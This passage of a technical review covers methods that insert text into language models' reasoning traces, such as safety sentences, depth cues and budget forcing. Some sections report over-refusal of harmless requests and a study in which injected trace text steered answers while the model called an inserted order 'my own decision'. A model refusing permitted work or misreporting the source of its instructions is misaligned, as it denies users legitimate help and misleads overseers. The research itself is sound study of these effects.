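| R1-Qwen-7B | 100.0 → 34.5 | 45.0 → 85.6 | 89.2 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0 → 62.5 | 62.5 → 81.9 | 93.0 → 46.4 |
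| R1-Qwen-32B | 100.0 → 95.0 | 55.0 → 75.6 | 92.0 → 89.4 |

The two sets of tests can't have been identical, since the R1 models refused far more harmful requests here before any insertion. Qwen3-8B's maths result is also strange, and shorter reasoning can't fully explain it, because the same model scored 82.3% when Li and colleagues had it skip nearly all its reasoning. It may have refused some of the problems, or the rerun may have been faulty. Still, a refusal rate alone is not enough to judge a safety insertion.

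The wording seems to cause much of the over-refusal. With an opening that Li and colleagues found by automatic search, R1-Qwen-7B answered 98.0% of the harmless requests, refused 67.5% of the harmful ones, and did no worse at maths. But when Ri and colleagues tested several other safety methods that act during generation, the methods either had little effect or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

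### What the attention maps show

Wu and colleagues use an analysis of *attention* to explain why a sentence in the trace might have more effect than the same sentence in the prompt. When a model computes the next token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the layer takes from it. These weights add up to one.

They compare two runs of R1-Qwen-14B on a question about how people made petrol bombs. One run has "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt, and the other has "I am a safe assistant" just after the opening think tag. With the sentence in the prompt, the model gave instructions, and its later reasoning tokens put little attention weight on the sentence. With the sentence after the think tag, the model refused, and the attention weight on the sentence was much higher. They conclude that a model's attention during reasoning goes mostly to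 the reasoning itself, so text in the prompt has less influence.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one question, one model and the attention weights of the final layer, although information from the prompt can also reach the reasoning through earlier layers. The refusal trace is only three sentences long, while the other trace runs to many paragraphs and so spreads its attention weights over far more tokens. A model that is already refusing would also probably put weight on a sentence about safety. A better test would be to block attention to that sentence and check whether the model still refuses.

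There is much stronger evidence that inserted text changes answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, they inserted a reason to leave out an item that models almost always include, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The insertion reduced the share of responses containing the item from over 99% to 43.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.9% for Qwen3-8B and 7.1% for the largest Qwen3 model.

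They also tested one such text, an angry order to omit Lincoln from a list of American presidents, in the user's message, the system prompt and the trace. DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln out every time, but it accounted for the order differently. It attributed the order to the user when it was in the user's message, to "the assistant's think section" when it was in the system prompt, and to "my own decision" when it was in the trace. Position probably matters more for less blunt requirements that a model can easily lose track of, as in IFEval and SEP.

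Whether the inserted text is in the first or second person matters little. When Wu and colleagues wrote the safety sentence with "You are" instead of "I am", results on XSTest changed by less than three points. In one trace, the model continued in the second person for a sentence and then went back to "I".

### Asking for less reasoning

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues use the method against overthinking. They take 500 competition maths problems and insert a sentence saying that the model needs to solve the problem "without thinking too much". The reminder in the prompt asks for the same thing. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

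| Reminder in prompt | Insertion in trace | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 3,281 (89.4%) | 3,101 (90.8%) | 3,926 (90.0%) |
| no | yes | 2,494 (88.6%) | 2,388 (90.0%) | 3,781 (90.6%) |
| yes | no | 2,836 (88.8%) | 2,718 (89.4%) | 3,454 (89.8%) |
| yes | yes | 2,043 (89.4%) | 1,891 (89.6%) | 3,151 (91.6%) |

Both R1 models wrote nearly a quarter less reasoning with the insertion, and almost 40% less when the reminder was added. Accuracy never changed by more than eight problems out of 500. The insertion had little effect on QwQ-32B, and the reminder had more. The counts exclude the answer.

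### Choosing the words and the moment automatically

The methods so far depend on a person choosing one sentence and where to insert it. Li and colleagues automate the choice of words with an evolutionary search. A language model writes candidate openings, and the program scores each by how well the reasoning model performs with it. GPT-4o then combines the best ones, or rewrites them with more or less of some behaviour, such as planning or expressing uncertainty. After several rounds, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the fixed opening for that model and task.

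For a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, the search raised average accuracy on four question sets from 53.9% to 57.1% and shortened its output by 34%. QwQ-32B gained 0.6 points with 12% fewer tokens. A badly chosen opening can lower scores. On a test of instruction following, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% normally, 47.5% when the search favoured behaviours that suit the task, and 30.6% when it favoured behaviours that don't.

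Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, choose both the phrase and the moment while the model is reasoning. Whenever the model leaves a blank line, the program checks how uncertain the next token is. If the uncertainty is high, it starts several continuations. One is the model's own, and others begin with a phrase that moves the work forward ("Next") or sums it up ("Putting it together"). The program keeps the continuation $S_i$ with the highest score:

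$$P(S_i)=\alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\mathrm{PPL}(S_i)^{-1}\right)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(R(S_i)\right)$$

$\mathrm{PPL}$ is *perplexity*, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text. $R$ measures how much the model's predictions change between its early layers and its last one, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of real reasoning. $\mathrm{Norm}$ puts the two on a common scale, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Perplexity alone would tend to favour repetition, since repeated text is very predictable.

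Across six sets of maths and science questions, four models wrote traces 40% to 50% as long as before, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Computation fell by less than trace length, because the model also writes the continuations that the program throws away.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method with individual parts removed. Qwen3-8B scored 74.5% without the method and 75.8% with all of it. Branching at every blank line instead of only the uncertain ones still gave 75.4%, so choosing where to branch contributed little to accuracy. Removing the layer score lowered accuracy to 74.4%, which eliminated the gain. Adding a phrase that invites the model to conclude cut traces to a third of their original length, but accuracy fell to 71.0%, with the largest losses on hard problems.

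Timing matters much more when the program also deletes text. In *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small detector reads the model's internal state at every token and estimates whether the model has reached a sufficient solution. Wang and colleagues train the detector on maths traces in which GPT-4o has marked the end of the first correct solution. When the estimate passes 0.5, the program goes back to the last sentence or line break, deletes what follows, and inserts a cue for the final answer. This uses the full intervention function, which can return a shorter trace than it received.

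Wang and colleagues tested five models on five question sets. Responses became 28% to 77% shorter, and accuracy matched or beat ordinary generation in 22 of the 25 combinations. Two controls on two of the models indicate that the benefit comes almost entirely from where the trace is cut, rather than from the words of the cue. Adding the cue after the full trace changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. Cutting the trace at a fixed point and adding the same cue lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 15.0 points, even though this kept the same amount of reasoning.

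All three methods have results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | What the program chooses | Average accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | the words | 79.3% → 79.4% | −14.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | the words and the moment | 74.5% → 75.8% | −49.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | the moment | 66.2% → 68.3% | −43.5% |

These rows can't be read as a ranking because the question sets and token limits differ. Wang and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3-8B averaged almost 15,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME in the tests by Li and colleagues. The results for *ROM* therefore provide little evidence about problems that need very long reasoning.

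## Three depths of reasoning and what each costs in accuracy

By the last unit-end token, StreamingThinker's model has written a note on every sentence of the input but hasn't answered the question. A program now inserts a phrase into the trace, and the phrase sets how much more the model writes before it answers. Tong and colleagues use three settings:

| Depth | What the program inserts | What the model does next |
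|---|---|---|
| D1 | "Now, let me direct output the answer" | answers at once |
| D2 | "Now, let me start the global thinking", with a reminder to focus on the main line of reasoning | combines its notes, then answers |
| D3 | the global-thinking phrase, and later "Wait, let me check again" | combines its notes, checks the result, then answers |

This is Wu and colleagues' intervention function with the position fixed in advance. A D3 trace is a D2 trace followed by a check. It takes two insertions because the second phrase goes in only after the model has finished combining its notes.

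Tong and colleagues insert the phrases both when they prepare the training data and at inference, once all the input has arrived.

### Three endings to the popcorn problem

The notes on the popcorn problem end with the total, 1,375, and Yusuf's share, 550, but without the difference that the question asks for.

At D1 the model gives the correct answer, 275, without showing the two subtractions needed to reach it, 1,375 − 550 = 825 and 825 − 550 = 275. Anyone who reads the trace as an explanation has to supply them.

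At D2 the model writes both subtractions, which takes two short sentences.

At D3 the model repeats the D2 ending, then rechecks the whole problem (the five batches of popcorn, the total, Yusuf's share and the difference) and finds no errors. Most of this repeats the same arithmetic in the same order, so it would catch an arithmetic error more easily than a misreading. The model does check one phrase that is easy to misread, confirming that "6 times the initial popping rate" means six times 100, not six times the previous 300.

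### When the immediate answer is wrong

In Tong and colleagues' logic example, the model has to decide whether a set of premises makes a conclusion true, false or unknown. The premises include that William Dickinson went to Westminster School and then the University of Edinburgh, and that the University of Edinburgh is in the United Kingdom. The conclusion is that his high school and university were both in the United Kingdom.

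At D1 the model answers "True". At D2 it finds that no premise gives the location of Westminster School, and answers "Unknown". Westminster School is in London, so the D1 answer is factually correct, but the premises don't establish it. The model probably supplied the location from general knowledge.

At D3 the model repeats the point about Westminster School and keeps the answer. In Tong and colleagues' example, D2 has already corrected a premature "True" to "Unknown", though they credit the D3 check with that correction.

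In the third example, the question is whether mitochondria play a role when the lace plant makes holes in its leaves by killing some of its own cells. It comes from the title of a 2011 study by Lord, Wertman and colleagues, *Do mitochondria play a role in remodelling lace plant leaves*. According to the passage, leaves treated with a drug that acts on a pore in the mitochondria had significantly fewer holes. The model's last note includes this result and the statement that blocking the pore suppressed the cell death.

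The model answers "No" at D1 and "Yes" at D2 and D3. This mistake is stranger than the one about Dickinson, where the model overlooked a gap in the premises, because here its answer contradicts the note it has just written. The evidence was already in the trace, but the model evidently also had to write out how it connected to the question.

The check at D3 does not change the answer from D2 in any of these examples. But the examples are only illustrations, and the popcorn problem makes D1 look better at maths than it is.

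### Accuracy and tokens on school maths

For their main comparison of depths, Tong and colleagues gave the models the whole input at once, so that the complications of live input couldn't cause any difference between settings. The models still reasoned sentence by sentence. The comparison also includes two versions of ordinary, or *batch*, reasoning, where the model reads everything and then reasons freely. One version is Qwen3 as released, and the other is the same model distilled on ordinary traces from Qwen3-32B.

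These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers:

| Setting | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 43.3% | 203 |
| D2 | 86.4% | 349 |
| D3 | 86.7% | 500 |
| Batch, distilled | 89.0% | 896 |
| Batch, original | 85.5% | 1,446 |

D2 uses 145 more tokens than D1 and doubles the accuracy. The check at D3 uses another 151 tokens and adds 0.3 points, which is about five of the 1,500 test questions and could easily be due to chance.

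One way to compare such steps is the number of tokens spent for each extra correct answer:

$$\frac{\text{extra tokens per question}}{\text{extra share of questions correct}}$$

This is 145 / 0.431, or about 340 tokens, for the step from D1 to D2. It is about 50,000 tokens for the step from D2 to D3, though that gain may not be real.

D2 is slightly more accurate than the original model and uses a quarter of the tokens, but the comparison is misleading because the original model had none of StreamingThinker's training on larger models' traces. Such distillation also helps ordinary reasoning, raising the batch score from 85.5% to 89.0% and making the traces 38% shorter.

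The distilled model is therefore the fairer baseline, though still an imperfect match because no second, larger model rewrote its training traces. Compared with it, D2 uses 61% fewer tokens and loses 2.6 points of accuracy. Wrong answers rise from 11.0% to 13.6%, an increase of nearly a quarter.

Tong and colleagues' data split also favours the fine-tuned models over the original. GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates (*LPDS*, 2026), and they divided its 7,500 problems at random into 6,000 for training and 1,500 for testing. Many test problems are therefore very likely to be training problems with new names and numbers. This overlap probably inflates the scores at every depth, and those of the distilled model too if it trained on the same questions, but it should affect the differences between depths less.

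### Where extra depth pays

Tong and colleagues ran the same comparison on five more test sets. MetaMathQA contains reworked maths problems. ProofWriter and LogicNLI supply facts and rules, and ask what follows from them. HotpotQA needs facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe about medical abstracts. The table gives accuracy in percent for both model sizes:

| Test set | 4B: D1 | D2 | D3 | Distilled | 1.7B: D1 | D2 | D3 | Distilled |
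|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 43.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 39.6 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| MetaMathQA | 66.2 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 18.0 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| ProofWriter | 59.2 | 80.1 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| LogicNLI | 62.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| HotpotQA | 55.2 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| PubMedQA | 59.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 |

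All these figures use the standard way of numbering token positions. Tong and colleagues also tried a numbering method designed for live input, and it never changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

Accuracy rises with depth in every row, but by very different amounts. Answering immediately lowers accuracy most in maths, where the model has to produce an exact number. On a test with three possible labels, guessing is right about a third of the time, so D1 can score fairly well there without much reasoning. At D1, the larger model scores far higher on MetaMathQA than on GSM-Symbolic, while the smaller one scores far lower. Tong and colleagues don't explain this difference.

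The check matters most for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on ProofWriter. Combining the notes raised its accuracy by only 7 points, but the check raised it by another 26.4, from 54.0% to 80.4%. The check used 165 tokens per question, or about 630 for each extra correct answer. Tong and colleagues call the global-thinking stage the biggest source of improvement, which is true on GSM-Symbolic but not here.

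A likely explanation is that a ProofWriter question can need several rules applied in the right order, and the small model often fails to complete the chain the first time. "Wait, let me check again" would then help mainly by prompting a second attempt. The larger model's result is consistent with this. It reached 80.1% at D2, so it had fewer errors to correct, and the check added 5.5 points. Tong and colleagues report only the totals, but a count of how often the check corrected a wrong answer or changed a right one to a wrong one would help test the explanation.

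On LogicNLI, by contrast, deeper reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. Its puzzles use arbitrary rules, for example that anyone who is not good is round. Going from D1 to D3 took the larger model from 683 tokens to 1,243 and from 62.7% to 64.5%. The distilled model, free to reason in any order, scored only 64.7%. The model's size probably limits what it can work out here, and more passes over the same notes don't help much. Training did help, since the original model scored 49.2%.

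The LogicNLI results also show that a shallow trace can be long. The passages are long and each sentence gets a unit, so the larger model wrote more tokens at D1 on LogicNLI than at D3 on either maths set.

D3 is roughly as accurate as distilled batch reasoning. It scored higher in four of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and its largest shortfall was 4 points. Whether it saves tokens depends on the task. D3 traces were 23% to 49% shorter than the distilled model's on the two maths sets and ProofWriter, but up to 24% longer on LogicNLI and HotpotQA, where they were longer for both models. For tasks like these last two, the reason to use StreamingThinker has to be the time it saves by reasoning while the input arrives.

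### Does it matter when the question comes?

The results so far have the question before the context. Tong and colleagues also tested the reverse order, with the 4-billion-parameter model and the input arriving sentence by sentence. This table compares the orders in that live setting, again in percent:

| Test set | D1: question first | D1: context first | D2: question first | D2: context first | D3: question first | D3: context first |
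|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 42.1 | 47.6 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| MetaMathQA | 65.7 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 58.8 | 52.8 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| LogicNLI | 60.3 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
| HotpotQA | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| PubMedQA | 57.9 | 56.2 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

On their project page, Tong and colleagues call context-first the harder order because the text that specifies what to look for comes after the context. At D2 and D3, the two orders differ by at most 2.1 points, and context-first is slightly harder except on MetaMathQA, where it is easier.

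The order of question and context matters much more at D1. On LogicNLI, the model lost 12.7 points when the question came last, because it wrote all its notes before seeing the question and then had to answer without using them further. Combining the notes recovered most of the loss. Depth therefore makes little difference on LogicNLI when the question comes first, but with the context first, going from D1 to D2 raised accuracy by 13.7 points.

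The result reverses on GSM-Symbolic at D1, where context-first leads by 5.5 points. Ordinary models often do better with the context first too. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and answer options first. They attribute the gap to each token drawing only on earlier ones, so the model processes options placed before the passage without information from it. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, and letting the models reason step by step halved the gap.

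Restating the conclusion may be why order matters so little at D2 and D3. In the question-first version of the Dickinson example, the D2 ending begins with this restatement, so the question appears both before and after the context. The context-first version, where the model has just read the question, omits that sentence. D1 has no such restatement. But this can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy on both LogicNLI and ProofWriter is higher with the question first at D1.

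Putting the question last can also make traces much longer, because the model has no basis for skipping sentences as it reads. On HotpotQA, where most of the text is irrelevant to the question, D1 used 1,172 tokens with the context first and about 260 with the question first, although the second figure comes from the test with the whole input available. Tong and colleagues attribute the longer traces to the model's cautious tendency to write something about every sentence. That can't fully explain them, because the original Qwen3-4B, reasoning in the ordinary way, also went from 617 tokens to 1,492 when the question moved to the end.

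Some of the extra notes are wrong as well as unnecessary. In the context-first version of the Dickinson example, the model applies a rule about supporters of the Portland Whigs, a political faction, and concludes that he never had a seat in Parliament. But the first sentence of the context states that he sat in the House of Commons. The model doesn't flag the contradiction at any depth, even during the check. The answer is unaffected only because the question is about his schools.

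### Style, and who chooses the depth

Tong and colleagues describe their use of inserted phrases as "enabling adjustable reasoning depth and style". Their experiments support only the claim about depth, because they measure accuracy, tokens and delay, none of which would show a change in the language, format or tone of a trace. Their training problems include a set of 50,000 that GPT-4o wrote under varied instructions and personas. They recommend this set for adapting the style of reasoning but don't test the result.

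The phrase "Wait, let me check again" is the closest thing to a style setting. Depending on the model and the task, it seems to add either depth or only a mannerism. It greatly improved the smaller model's accuracy on ProofWriter, but made the larger model's traces on GSM-Symbolic 43% longer with no clear benefit.

In their experiments, Tong and colleagues choose one depth for a whole test set, and their method has no step that estimates how hard a question is, although they write that depth "adapts to question complexity". Choosing a depth for each question could save tokens, but it is difficult to know in advance which questions need only D1. Qwen3-4B got 43.3% of the GSM-Symbolic questions right at D1, and the extra tokens at D2 were wasted on most of those.

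A follow-up from the same group, *AdaSR* (2026), trains the model to do this with reinforcement learning. It rewards correct format, accuracy and sensible use of computation, and assigns credit separately to the reasoning during the input and the reasoning after it. Otherwise a correct answer would reward every token equally, including useless notes. The resulting model balanced accuracy, computation and delay better than one fine-tuned on ready-made traces.

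*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains only the first token of the output, which decides whether the model opens a reasoning phase. The models learned to reason on harder questions and skip reasoning on easier ones, using about 2% of the training compute of earlier adaptive methods. Because the choice has only two outcomes, the method has no equivalent of D2, the setting that brought most of the gain on school maths.

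## Using boundary tokens while the input is still arriving

StreamingThinker's notes on each sentence save time only if the model writes them while the rest of the input is still arriving. An ordinary model can't do this because it processes the whole input (*prefill*) before it writes its output one token at a time (*decoding*). To let the two stages overlap, Tong and colleagues changed which tokens the model can attend to, how it numbers them and how the software stores them. The boundary tokens synchronize the reading and the reasoning.

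### Hiding later sentences

A training example contains all the input sentences, followed by all the reasoning units. Each token in a language model can normally attend to every token before it, so the unit about sentence 3 could use sentence 7. The model would then learn to rely on information it won't have when the input arrives live.

The *streaming mask* prevents this. For a token in unit $t$ and a token in context sentence $s$, it adds this term to the attention score:

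$$M=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le t\\ -\infty & \text{if } s>t\end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so unit 3 gets nothing from sentence 4 onwards.

The mask doesn't change the text of the examples, and later sentences may have influenced earlier units, as with the skipped sentence about the skillet. In such cases, training teaches the model to guess. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, reduce this risk in their training data. They have a language model check each piece of output for anything that depends on later input, and discard the examples that fail.

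### Two sets of position numbers

Attention also depends on token positions. Rotary position encoding, the usual way to represent them, rotates the vectors used to compute each attention score by an angle that depends on position, so the score reflects the distance between two tokens. Reasoning tokens normally continue the input's position numbering, which works only if the input is complete. A GSM-Symbolic problem averages about 95 tokens, and StreamingThinker starts reasoning after about 21. If those 21 tokens take positions 0 to 20, the next input token and the first reasoning token would both get position 21.

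Tong and colleagues avoid the clash by numbering the input and the reasoning separately, each from zero. They add that this puts each unit closest to its own sentence, which can only be roughly true. Even a D1 trace on GSM-Symbolic has about 200 tokens, twice as many as the input, so the later units end up further from their sentences. Since the new numbering hardly affected accuracy when the whole input was available, its main value is probably that it lets the model read and write at the same time.

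### Two caches

In each layer, a model stores a *key* vector and a *value* vector for every token it processes. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to set the attention weights and takes information from the values. The stored vectors form the *key-value cache*, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token.

An ordinary model has one cache in one fixed order, so it can't take in a new sentence while it is writing. StreamingThinker has a source cache for the input and a target cache for the reasoning. The software merges them before each unit so that the model can attend to both, and splits them again afterward. In a test on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, merging and splitting took about 0.01 seconds per problem in total, and peak memory was about the same as for batch reasoning.

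### The counting rule

The software counts the sentence-end tokens in the input, $N_{\text{EOS}}$, and the unit-end tokens in the reasoning, $N_{\text{EOT}}$. Before each unit, it arranges for the input available to the model to satisfy

$$N_{\text{EOS}} = N_{\text{EOT}} + 1$$

The model then has exactly one sentence that it hasn't yet reasoned about. If the next sentence hasn't arrived, the model waits. If several have arrived, the software gives the model only a slice of the source cache, because the mask in training never let the model see more than one new sentence at a time.

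Suppose there are three sentences and each unit takes 3 seconds to write. In the fast case a sentence arrives every second, and in the slow case every 4 seconds.

| Unit | Fast: starts | Sentences received | Sentences in slice | Ends | Slow: starts | Sentences received | Sentences in slice | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 | 1 | 4 s | 4 s | 1 | 1 | 7 s |
| 2 | 4 s | 3 | 2 | 7 s | 8 s | 2 | 2 | 11 s |
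| 3 | 7 s | 3 | 3 | 10 s | 12 s | 3 | 3 | 15 s |

In the fast case, the whole input has arrived when unit 2 starts, but the model gets only the first two sentences. It finishes its notes 7 seconds after the input ends. In the slow case, it waits a second before units 2 and 3, and finishes its notes 3 seconds after the input ends. The software then inserts the phrase that sets the depth.

The loop in Tong and colleagues' published algorithm runs only while sentences are arriving. In the fast case, this would leave units 2 and 3 unwritten, so a working version presumably writes any remaining units first.

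### If the model miscounts

The schedule depends on the model writing exactly one unit-end token per sentence. Tong and colleagues don't report how often the model fails to do this, and the effects described here are inferences from the algorithm.

If the model leaves out the token after unit 1, the slice stays at one sentence. The model keeps writing about that sentence, or invents a continuation, while the other sentences accumulate in the cache. The count is correct again once the model writes the token, so the main effect is delay. If it never writes the token, only a length limit would end the unit.

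An extra token is probably worse, because the error persists. Suppose the model splits its note on sentence 1 into two units. The count is now 2, so the software adds sentence 3 to the slice before the model has written its note on sentence 2. When the model finishes that note, the count reaches 3 and the software inserts the depth phrase, although there is no note on sentence 3. At D2 or D3 the model can make up for the missing note, since it now has the whole input, but at D1 it answers immediately. In the popcorn problem, the missing note would be the one with the total and Yusuf's share.

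### Where the time saving comes from

Tong and colleagues measured the delay between the last token of the input and the first token of the answer when words arrived at 150 a minute, about the speed of speech. On GSM-Symbolic, Qwen3-4B's delay was 47.7 seconds with batch reasoning, 0.66 seconds with streaming at D1 and 9.8 seconds with streaming at D3. Across all six test sets, streaming at D3 reduced the delay by 56% to 82%.

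However, the batch figure comes from the original model, which writes much longer traces. Its delay works out at 0.033 seconds per token. At that rate, one can estimate how long each trace would take if the model wrote all of it after the input ended:

| Setting | Tokens | Estimated time to write them all | Measured delay, streaming | Measured delay, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 203 | 6.7 s | 0.7 s | 6.3 s |
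| D2 | 349 | 11.5 s | 6.0 s | 11.9 s |
| D3 | 500 | 16.5 s | 9.8 s | 15.5 s |
| Batch, distilled | 896 | 29.6 s | | |
| Batch, original | 1,446 | 47.7 s | | |

By this estimate, ordinary distillation accounts for about 18 of the 38 seconds that D3 saves. StreamingThinker's shorter traces account for another 13, and reasoning while the input arrives accounts for only about 7. D3 still reduces the delay by about two thirds compared with the distilled model.

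The 0.66-second delay at D1 is surprisingly short. The model can generate about 20 tokens in that time, but an average unit has around 40, and the model can't start the last unit until the last sentence is complete. The measurement may leave out part of that unit, but the true delay would probably still be only a second or two.

Su and colleagues separate the effects of training and streaming more directly. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B had a delay of 41.9 seconds before fine-tuning, 20.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.5 after fine-tuning with parallel streams. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about four fifths of the total reduction. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 88.9% with parallel streams.

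The saving also depends on how the input arrives. A GSM-Symbolic problem takes 28 seconds to speak, and the model needs about 7 seconds to write its notes, so it could keep up with input arriving about four times as fast as speech. If a user pastes in the whole problem at once, the model can't write notes while the input arrives, and the delay at D3 would be about 16 seconds. Streaming also helps less when the question comes last. In that case the delay at D3 was 20.5 seconds, because the model left more of its reasoning until after the input.

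### Simple interleaving

A simpler design places each unit right after its sentence in a single sequence, so it needs only one cache. Tong and colleagues object that this format is unlike the text in the model's original training, and that the model can't take in new input until it has finished the current unit.

The problem raised by the first objection has only a small effect in the reported results. Interleaving was at most 1.5 points less accurate than parallel streaming, and it was slightly more accurate on MetaMathQA at D2 and D3.

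The comparison seems unfair to interleaving, which shows much longer delays. On all six test sets, the interleaved delay at D1 is 0.031 seconds per token in the trace, as expected if the model wrote all its notes after the input ended. In live use, it could write most of them between sentences. A GSM-Symbolic sentence takes about 6 seconds to say, and the model needs less than 2 seconds to reason about it. If the software stored incoming words while the model reasoned, an interleaved model should be nearly as fast as a parallel one.

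Parallel caches save little time on text because prefill takes only 0.19 seconds per problem in total. They are more useful for video, where processing the frames takes longer and an interleaved model has to stop reasoning while it encodes new ones. *Think-as-You-See* (2026) applies the merged and split caches and the streaming mask to video for this reason.

### Other schedules for text

Models can also coordinate reading and reasoning without boundary tokens. At each computation step, the models that Su and colleagues train read one input token and write one token in every output stream, or a dash if there is nothing to write. This keeps the streams synchronized without counting sentences and units.

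*Answering While You Type* (Dragunov, Mikhalchuk and Razzhigaev, 2026) uses sentence boundaries to draft the answer itself. At each boundary, the model checks its draft against the request so far, keeps the opening part that still fits and rewrites the rest. This works only if the model drafts faster than the user types.

The median reduction in work after the last sentence arrived, averaged over six tasks, was 14.4-fold for Gemma-3-12B but only about 1.2-fold for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Average quality fell by 2.8 to 6.1 points, and Qwen3-8B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 83.5% to 52.4%. In a related test with a diffusion model, which can rewrite any part of its answer, the last sentence left the whole draft intact in 46% of requests and none of it in 42%. StreamingThinker's notes should be less vulnerable to late information because they mostly record facts, and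 the conclusion comes at the end.

### Learning when to think

The counting rule adapts to the speed of the input but not to its content. *From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the group behind StreamingThinker, classifies that system's schedule as a fixed rhythm. It contrasts such rules with policies that a model learns from examples or through reinforcement learning.

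Most of the work on learned timing concerns audio and video, which have no full stops to trigger a unit of reasoning. *SHANKS* (2025), an early speech system, uses a fixed rule and reasons about each chunk of speech while the user speaks the next. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) instead trains a model to start reasoning once the question is complete enough, which may be before the speaker finishes.

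In *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model choose every half second whether to wait or write a short thought. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with suitable timing, then apply reinforcement learning. The reward covers the answer, the format, the quality and consistency of the thoughts, and the length of the final thought after the speech ends. It gives the most weight to timing, and a thought scores well on timing when it comes close to a point where the speaker says something relevant to the answer.

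On 8,959 questions in synthetic speech, the fully trained model answered 70.3% correctly, compared with 67.6% for the untrained model under the same half-second procedure. The untrained model scored 70.8% when it received the complete question first, so the training recovered most of the accuracy lost under the live procedure. Fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy to 66.1%, which suggests that copying well-timed examples was not enough.

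The evidence for a gain in speed is weaker. The final thought shrank only from 10.4 tokens to 9.0. The software also reprocesses all the earlier audio at every decision instead of reusing a cache, so the experiment can't show how fast the method would be in practice. On 186 human recordings, the fully trained model scored 65.1%, compared with 64.0% for the untrained model and 68.8% for fine-tuning alone. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

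Song and colleagues don't train the model to choose when to answer, which it always does after the speech ends. Video systems often need to learn this because the relevant event may come long after the question. In Liu, Guo and colleagues' *Thinking in Streaming Video* (2026), the model writes a short thought about every chunk of video and then a token for either silence or a response. If it responds at step $t_{\text{resp}}$ and the right moment was $t_{\text{gt}}$, the reward for timing is

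$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|t_{\text{resp}}-t_{\text{gt}}|}{w}\right)$$

where $w$ is the largest error that still earns anything. Answering too early costs as much as answering too late.

A system can also do well without learning when to think. In *Video Streaming Thinking* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons whenever a clip reaches a set number of tokens, before any question arrives, and is rewarded only for its final answer. It responded 15.7 times faster than Video-R1, which reasons after the question, and scored 5.4 points higher on a video reasoning test. The only experiment so far to compare learned and fixed timing on StreamingThinker's text problems with the same model and training data is the group's own *AdaSR*, which learns how much to reason as well as when.

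## Forcing the reasoning to run longer or stop sooner

StreamingThinker's software times the reasoning by counting sentences and units. *Budget forcing* counts tokens and needs only one boundary token, the end-of-thinking token. A program inserts this token to stop the reasoning or blocks it to keep the reasoning going. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced the method in *s1* (January 2025) as a simple way to use more or less computing power on a question.

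### The algorithm

The program has a token limit $B$ and a maximum number of forced continuations $C$. It applies these rules as the model writes:

1. If the trace has reached $B$ tokens, the program appends the end-of-thinking token, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers.
2. If the model tries to end the reasoning earlier, and the program has forced fewer than $C$ continuations, the program discards the end-of-thinking token, appends "Wait" and lets the model go on.
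3. In all other cases, the program leaves the model's token as it is.

With $C=0$ the method can only shorten a trace.

In one example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It spells out the word, counts two and is about to stop when the program appends "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The program doesn't check whether the first count was right, so it would have appended "Wait" after a correct count too.

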